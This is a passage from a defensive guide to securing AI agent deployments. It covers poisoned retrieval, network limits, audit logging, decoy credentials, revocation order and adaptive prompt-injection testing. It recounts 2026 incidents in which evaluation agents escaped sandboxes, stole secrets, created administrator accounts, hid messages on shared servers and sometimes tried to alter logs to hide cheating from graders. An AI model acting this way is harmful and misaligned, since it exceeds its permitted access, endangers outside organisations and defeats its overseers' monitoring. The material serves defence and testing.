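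Nobody can review every author in an open web index, but many questions have answers on several independent sites. The best of these defences for such an index is therefore to answer from each page separately and combine the results, as ReliabilityRAG does, while using a search engine that is hard to manipulate. The operator should count pages from the same owner as one vote, because an attacker can publish ten pages almost as easily as one. GuardRAG suits this setting less well because honest sites often describe the same fact in similar words.

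The operator can also use the voting formula to decide when to trust an answer. If an answer leads by at least five votes, two planted pages cannot have produced that lead. If the lead is smaller, the agent can report that the sources disagree or are too few. Some questions have only one or two relevant pages on the web, and no method of combining answers helps with those. An agent should not make a payment or delete data based on such an answer until someone has checked it against a source that the attacker could not edit.

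## Limiting spread, detecting misuse and revoking access

Some planted documents will get past the filters, and some harmful tool calls past the authorisation checks. Defenders therefore have to plan for an agent that someone has already misled, or an intruder who already holds its credential. The damage then depends on what the agent can reach from its machine and how long it keeps its access.

### Closing the routes off the machine

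A network segment is a part of a network that other parts can reach only through a controlled gateway. If the support agent's segment connects only to the helpdesk and the model provider, a stolen database password is useless on the agent's machine, which has no route to the database. The gateway should also block outbound connections to any destination that isn't on an approved list.

Before adding a service to that list, the defender should check what the service can fetch or forward for the agent. OpenAI's evaluation agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package server that had it. OpenAI calls this transitive access and now blocks it for high-risk workloads. An access graph shows such a route as a path from the workload through the permitted service to the internet.

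A workload must also not be able to change its own network limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials set up public load balancers, which pass outside traffic to internal machines. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of public load balancers. It now limits network access separately at the sandbox and at the cluster, so an agent that gets past one limit still faces the other.

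An agent can also get out by using the identity of its host machine, which an agent at Hugging Face took from the cloud's metadata service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI said that agents had done the same in its own cloud. They had first taken over a machine through a known operating-system flaw, after which a rule that blocked only workloads would not have stopped them. The machine's identity should therefore have very few rights. OpenAI now also runs each research workload in a small virtual machine, which puts another barrier between the agent's code and the host.

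Each workload needs its own storage as well as its own credential, so that agents cannot leave keys for one another. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced its package server with a rebuilt one that no longer relied on a shared credential. That day, the new server refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, an agent got through by another route. The refused attempts showed that agents were still looking for a way out, so a control that refuses such requests should also raise an alert.

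### What to record

An investigator needs to trace an agent's action back to the request and the text that led to it. The record for one payment by the invoice agent might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Employee 214, run 8817 |
| What did the agent read? | Invoice 5520, version 3, and two wiki passages |
| Which credential did it use? | Token 91, issued for run 8817 |
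| What did it call? | Payment tool, £480, supplier account ending in 302 |
| What was the result? | Accepted at 14:06:31 |

The log should contain an identifier for the token but never the token itself. The agent's software should send the run number with every request, so that an entry in the payment system's log can be traced to the prompt that led to it. A subagent needs its own run number and the number of the run that started it.

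The agent's accounts should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors used.

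Shortened log entries can omit evidence that investigators need. According to noze, a simple search of the logs from the Hugging Face intrusion found only 25% of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Investigators recovered four times as many after decoding it, which was possible only because the logs held the full content.

### Linking events into one case

When an intruder uses a valid credential, the service records a permitted request from a known account. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, notes that commands on a compromised worker may appear to come from a legitimate service account. It recommends comparing the machine's own records with the cluster and cloud audit logs.

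Suppose a worker opens a file that contains credentials. Its account then lists secrets it has never listed before, and a few minutes later the cloud provider logs the same account at a new IP address. A restart could explain the first event, a software release the second and a server move the third. If all three happen within ten minutes, the monitoring system should group them into one case and raise that case's severity.

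Suppose a company has 2,000 agent runs a day, and each of these events occurs in 1% of harmless runs. Separate alerts would produce 60 false alarms a day. If the events are independent, all three occur together in

0.01³ = 0.000001

of harmless runs, or about once in 500 days. In practice they are not independent, because a software update can cause all three at once, so the true rate will be higher. The combined rule also misses an intruder who causes only two of the events, so the weaker signals still belong in the log.

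How a system groups events also matters. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026, observed by Sysdig, in which an attacker used two stolen cloud credentials through 11 network addresses. A system that grouped events by address could have split this into 11 small cases. Grouping by credential would have produced two, which the system could have combined if it had a record that both credentials came from the same machine.

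Elastic's product uses a language model to link alerts. The company demonstrated it by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data, so the demonstration does not show how many false alarms the product would raise in a working company. Elastic also lists habits that suggest an agent is at work, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. It advises using these habits as context for other alerts, and not blocking activity because of them alone.

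An organisation that runs the agent itself can also check the model's written reasoning for evidence. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. Victims of someone else's agent don't have access to its reasoning.

### Decoy credentials

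A decoy credential looks like a working key but opens nothing, and no legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it is enough to raise an alarm. Defenders can leave decoys where an intruder is likely to look, such as a settings file, an old wiki page or the secrets store. If each location has a different decoy, the one that triggers the alarm shows which location the intruder has read.

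Decoys work best against intruders that test everything they find. Suppose a store holds 18 real keys and two decoys, and an intruder tries keys in random order. The chance that at least one of the first five is a decoy is

1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) ≈ 45%

After ten keys, the chance that the intruder has touched a decoy is 76%. An intruder who goes straight for the key labelled "payments" may never touch one, so a lack of alerts does not mean the store is safe.

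False alarms are rare but possible. A secret scanner may test whether a decoy key works, and an employee may try one out of curiosity. The organisation's own agent may also try one while looking for a way around an obstacle, which is worth an alarm even though no outsider is involved. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but its report gives no details or results.

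### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded in 2026

On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, a search for open services on many machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation, saying it was unnecessary. By then, the agents had held administrator rights on the server for several hours and had created two administrator accounts. They ran their first confirmed commands through the server on 29 June.

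The alert seemed less serious, perhaps because attack-like behaviour is expected in a security test. But knowing which evaluation caused the activity did not establish that the activity was allowed. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that responders had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise its significance.

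The next alert came on 5 July, after the server failed. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to reach the internet.

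Hugging Face's first account of how it detected the intrusion is more favourable than its later one. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face credited a language model that sorts security signals, and said that linking those signals exposed the intrusion. According to noze, the timeline of 27 July says that several security systems had raised signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their severity in time. Both accounts can be true if the linking happened late. Almost 58 hours passed between the agents' first successful read of a worker's credentials and their last recorded action on 13 July, which came after the security team had cut network access.

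Hugging Face then closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. A serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. To analyse the logs, the company first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on the company's own servers also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

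OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool noticed unusual identity-related requests from the package server's accounts.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 h 40 min | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 3 h 56 min | Agents take over the host machine |
| 4 h 45 min | Agents create a new administrator account |
| 5 h 34 min | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |
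| 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the new account |

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used as a message board. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster and its databases. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models involved. Six days later, it found another copy still running. To stop an agent completely, an organisation needs a list of every copy.

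The companies discovered they were investigating the same event only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, had reported in July that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it. A spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. OpenAI's later report confirms the delay, although it dates the first contact to 17 July, when OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected.

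### Which step has to be automatic

The time an intruder keeps a stolen credential is

*T* = *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(revoke)

Suppose a hypothetical team's alerts take 10 minutes to reach the on-call engineer. She needs 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is real and another 15 to find and revoke the credential, so *T* is 55 minutes. The table compares this with recorded attacks, as if each attack began at the start of those 55 minutes.

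| Recorded attack | Time | What the team is doing by then |
|---|---|---|
| First data taken from a key store | 5 minutes | Nobody has seen the alert |
| Deep access from a compromised account | 15 minutes | Investigating |
| Hugging Face's credentials shared with other agents | 26 minutes | Investigating |
| Database theft in the Sysdig case | Under 1 hour | Revoking, or just finished |
| One worker to several Hugging Face clusters | Under 13 hours | Finished long before |

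The five minutes include the agent's search for the secret, so the team would have had even less time.

The engineer's decision takes the longest, so automating only the revocation doesn't help enough.

| Arrangement | Notice | Decide | Revoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 10 min | 30 min | 15 min | 55 min |
| A script revokes the credential | 10 min | 30 min | 1 min | 41 min |
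| Faster paging as well | 2 min | 30 min | 1 min | 33 min |
| Software suspends the credential at once | 1 min | 0 min | 1 min | 2 min |

The decision to suspend the credential therefore has to be automatic, which also removes the wait for someone to answer the page. The engineer still investigates, but she decides whether to restore access instead of whether to remove it. Even the two-minute figure holds only if the service checks for suspended credentials. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry, so they accept a suspended token until it expires.

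OpenAI has adopted a slower rule for monitoring agents' reasoning. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. For the 19 July alert, such a rule would have called for a pause at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. It would have been too slow for the key-store theft. OpenAI is also working on software that stops an evaluation when nobody answers.

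### The order of revocation

Revoking credentials in the wrong order can leave the intruder with a way to get new ones. If responders delete a forged administrator token but keep the signing key, the intruder can create another within seconds. If they replace the key while the intruder still controls the server, the intruder can steal the new key too. The following order avoids both problems.

1. Pause the agent, suspend the credential that raised the alarm and cut the affected machines off from the network. Keep their disks and logs as evidence.
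2. Replace signing keys on a clean machine and make every service reject the old ones. Revoke anything else that can produce new access, such as refresh tokens and keys that enrol devices.
3. Remove the accounts, devices, permissions and extra secrets that the intruder created.
4. Replace every credential the intruder could have read, starting with the most powerful, whether or not the logs show its use.
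5. Rebuild the affected machines from trusted copies before giving them new credentials.
6. Remove planted documents and every indexed or cached copy of them, memory entries, scheduled tasks and altered software packages, and only then restart the agent.

Two events at OpenAI show why stolen keys and altered files still matter after a break-in. In one, the package server's stolen signing key was reused six days after the theft. In the other, agents replaced a trusted software image in the server's cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it, but a machine restarted from that cache could have.

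Responders may have to change the order. If the intruder is deleting backups, for example, revoking the right to delete comes before everything else.

### When the alarm is false

Stopping an agent by mistake can cause harm. If a payment agent is stopped after sending money but before recording the payment, it could pay the same invoice again when it restarts. A support agent that stops on a Friday evening may leave customers without answers until Monday. Anyone who learns how to trigger the alarm can also use it to shut the agent down.

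Even a fairly accurate rule can cause many more false stops than correct ones, because real intrusions are rare. If a rule wrongly fires in 0.5% of the company's 2,000 daily runs, it stops ten harmless runs a day. With one real intrusion a year, that is 3,650 false stops for each correct one, and the staff would soon switch the rule off. Automatic suspension therefore suits signals with few innocent explanations, such as the use of a decoy or several linked events.

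The company can also make a false stop less disruptive. Suspending a credential is easier to reverse than deleting it, and the software can pause the agent between tool calls instead of in the middle of one. When the signs of misuse are weaker, the company could revoke only the agent's permission to write or send, so that the agent can still look things up during the investigation. The team should agree beforehand who may stop each agent and who may restart it, because an engineer who fears blame for halting the payroll will wait for more evidence.

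### Misuse that stays hard to see

Outbound limits do little against misuse through a service the agent needs for its work. For example, Mandiant's testers had an assistant copy repositories to their own GitHub account. At Hugging Face, the agents communicated entirely through public services, and noze points out that alarms based on a site's reputation do not detect such traffic. The defender can restrict the agent to the organisation's own accounts on the service and limit traffic volume, but a short secret in an ordinary-looking message could still get through.

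Linking events also works less well against a patient intruder. The agents in July made thousands of attempts in a few days, but an intruder who makes one ordinary request a day may never cause two suspicious events within the same ten minutes. A longer window would catch more of these cases but would also link more unrelated events. Revoking a credential, even quickly, cannot bring back data the intruder has already copied.

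## Testing a deployment and judging the result

An organisation that has installed these controls still has to test whether they work. An access rule may contain a mistake, a filter may miss an attack, and an alert may go to a mailbox nobody reads. A test helps only if the testers decide beforehand what counts as a failure and their attacks are about as good as those the agent will face.

### What counts as a failure

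Each threat needs its own definition, because an attack can fail by one measure and succeed by another.

| Threat | Failure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | The agent or its credential reaches a system outside the task | That system's login records |
| Privilege escalation | A service accepts a request that uses a right beyond the task | The service's audit log |
| Corpus poisoning | The answer presents the planted claim as true | The answer, read by a person |
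| Injection or poisoning that leads to an action | A tool call has the wrong recipient, amount or file | The tool's own records |

Testers should check the systems the agent acted on rather than rely on its own account, since an agent can send money to a stranger and report only that it finished the task. They should also record how far each attempted attack got. If a planted instruction leads the model to request a payment and the authorisation check refuses it, the attack got past the model and was stopped by the check. A report that gives only the final outcome would not show how much depended on that one check.

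Testers also have to run the same tasks without an attack and count how many the agent no longer completes, because an agent can avoid paying false invoices by refusing every invoice.

### Testing in an isolated copy

Agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic have reached real systems, so a test copy of the deployment needs invented data, credentials that work only inside it, and no route to the internet or the production network. If the model runs on a provider's servers, a gateway should allow only that connection. The copy's permissions must still match the real ones, or the results won't apply to the real deployment. A program can compare the two permission lists before each test.

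Testers can find the cause of a failure more easily if they start by testing one control at a time. To test the authorisation check, they can send it forbidden calls directly, as Mellafe Zuvic did with agent frameworks, without first misleading a model. They can try every test credential on every service, search for restricted documents from accounts that aren't allowed to read them, and submit a false page to the people who review the corpus. To test detection, they can use a decoy key and measure how long the agent's real credential takes to stop working.

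The whole chain needs testing too, because the same attack can get past several controls. Suppose a filter, the model and the authorisation check each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the same attacks get past all three, 10% get through.

Testers also have to choose which kind of attacker to imitate. Natanzi and Tang list seven, including someone who controls outside content, a user who sends many queries and learns from the responses, a supplier who tampers with a component, and an insider with access to logs and settings. One person may take several of these roles in turn, for example by planting a web page and then using the agent's response to gain more access.

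### What attack success rate leaves out

Most studies of poisoned documents report the attack success rate before and after adding a defence. *Prevented is Not Protected* examines what this comparison misses. For each question, the researchers saved four answers, using the clean and the poisoned corpus, each with and without the defence. They kept the attacker's false answer, the model and its settings the same for all four.

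On the poisoned corpus, let *P* be the share of questions on which the defence removes the false answer, and *J* the share on which the false answer appears only with the defence. The net reduction is

*N* = *P* − *J*

The researchers also measured *H*, the change in false answers that the defence causes on the clean corpus. With one planted passage per question from HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers were false without the defence. An adapted version of the defence TrustRAG removed 20 of these false answers but introduced 20 others, so *N* was zero. On the clean corpus, false answers rose from 17 to 29, so *H* was 12 percentage points. Someone who counted only prevented attacks would conclude that TrustRAG stopped a third of the original 60.

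These counts come from text matching, which treats any answer containing the attacker's phrase as a success. The researchers read the 40 changed answers and found that 16 of the 20 removals were real, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. They then had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim. The table shows false answers per 100 questions with one planted passage.

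| Defence | HotpotQA, text match | HotpotQA, judged | Natural Questions, text match | Natural Questions, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg, adapted from RobustRAG | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Prompt advising caution | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

The cautious prompt looks worst because it increased false answers by both measures. KeywordAgg made almost no difference on HotpotQA, although it halved the judged rate of false answers on Natural Questions. TrustRAG appears useless on HotpotQA by text matching but is the best of the three by the judged rate.

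Detectors that examine retrieval scores also did worse when the attack changed. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 1%, two of them caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA that used one planted passage, but none of 96 that used five. The five planted passages filled every place in the results, so the detectors presumably had no genuine passages to compare them with.

The judge was often uncertain. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with people on 64 of the 69 where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26. It also could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so we don't know how much accuracy TrustRAG loses on clean questions. The study used adapted versions of the defences, and its main model was the small Llama 3 8B. Its ranking may not hold for other versions or models,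 but its method can be used to test any defence. For example, it could be used on GuardRAG, which Jiao and colleagues scored by text matching, although they also reported accuracy and wrongly removed passages.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the prompt-injection results above, contains 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. The agent carries out whole tasks with tools in simulated settings such as banking and travel, so the benchmark measures the actions it takes as well as the work it completes. But the standard attack texts are fixed, so a defence can learn to recognise them.

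In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. At least eight of the defences targeted prompt injection, and the rest targeted jailbreaks. For each defence, the researchers chose from automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and revise it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

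| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt to separate instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to flag injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

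Fixed AgentDojo attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two and 2% against Meta SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers did not test them all on the same benchmarks. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some detectors, access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. None of the 12 defences works by taking permissions away from the agent.

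Later work tested weaker attackers and other kinds of defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each attack six times, given only the success rates of earlier versions. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the revisions raised the attacks' success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. Defences that restrict actions or track the origin of data resisted the revised attacks better. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan, the success rate rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

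Open-ended requests were much riskier than fully specified ones. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. An average over both kinds of task would understate the risk for an organisation whose employees mostly make open-ended requests.

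In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work on Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The results justify cautious confidence in checks outside the model, but the team used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

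### What the newer benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | More open-ended tasks, such as shopping and coding | Attacks that respond to the defence |
| DTap | More than 50 simulated environments modelled on services such as PayPal and Google Workspace | A focus on added defences, since its attacking agent targets the agent's own software |
| AutoDojo | Attacks revised against the agent and its defence | New settings, since it reuses those of AgentDojo and AgentDyn |

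They can help a defender choose a model or a filter. But none of them includes an organisation's own accounts, permissions and documents, so they cannot show whether the support agent can still edit the staff wiki.

### Results for current models

Fixed attacks are now a weak test of the strongest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had 16 cooperating agents attack seven models in 100 scenarios. The agents had up to 320 attempts per scenario to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

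| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The unwanted calls were harmless, such as recording a health measurement when the task was to book a tutor. A model might resist harmful calls more often because it recognises the harm. Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, had switched off the Gemini defences that operate outside the model, so the results apply to the models rather than to finished products.

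The attacker's strength made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when older Gemini Flash models ran the attacking agents, but attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios when a second copy of Argon ran them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise argues that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility. Google also tries each attack on many conversation histories, because a real attacker does not know what the user has already said.

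Anthropic's figures cover other models and a different benchmark. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol, so switching to a cheaper variant can weaken an agent even if its other controls stay the same. Anthropic, which produced these figures, also developed the best-scoring model.

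### What no successes can prove

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

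| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable to the same attackers. This estimate does not account for better attackers. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, so repeating ten attack texts 30 times each gives much less information than trying 300 different ones.

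Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test in which 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. We would expect this if some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, since further attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed.

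Attackers who learn from earlier attempts can succeed more often than their early success rate predicts. At the rate Kurakin and colleagues saw in the first 150 attempts on Gemini 4 Argon, attacks would have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios after 320 attempts, but they succeeded in 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly chance. A defender should measure how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

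By contrast, if the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, *p* is zero and repeated attempts will also fail, unless the software enforcing the permission has a flaw. Testers may also be able to check every case instead of a sample. In the earlier example of an office with 40 users and 100 folders, a program can try all 3,800 forbidden combinations and confirm that the system refuses each one.

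Software that enforces restrictions can have flaws, as Artifactory and the early version of ScopeGate did, so testers should send malformed values as well as forbidden ones, and the organisation has to keep the software patched. An agent also needs certain permissions to do its work, so testers still need to measure how often someone can mislead it into misusing them.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter works only if it recognises the secret, and the agents in Irregular's simulation got past one by disguising a password.

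### A list for the reviewer

Someone who has to approve a deployment should ask for the following evidence:

- the access map, with permissions exported from the live systems and the result of trying each forbidden combination
- a definition of failure for each threat, written before the test
- the number of different scenarios, attempts and successes, and the highest rate the result still allows
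- the attacker's model, knowledge of the defence and number of attempts
- results for the same tasks with and without an attack, and with and without each defence
- records of tool calls, and a sample of answers that a person has checked
- the measured time from a staged alarm to a suspended credential

A test is weak if it uses only published attack texts, reports a single average across all tasks, or relies on the agent's own account of what it did. Its results are also suspect if the tested model or settings differ from those deployed, if the defence's vendor chose the attacks, or if nobody counted the harmless tasks that the agent refused.

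Even a good result applies only to the system that the testers examined.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | The access map, forbidden calls and the whole chain |
| New model, version or cheaper variant | Injections, poisoned answers and completed tasks |
| New data source or group of editors | Admission to the corpus, readers' rights and poisoned answers |
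| New prompt, filter or threshold | Attacks on that control, false refusals and the whole chain |
| Stronger models available to attackers | Adaptive attacks, even if the deployment has not changed |
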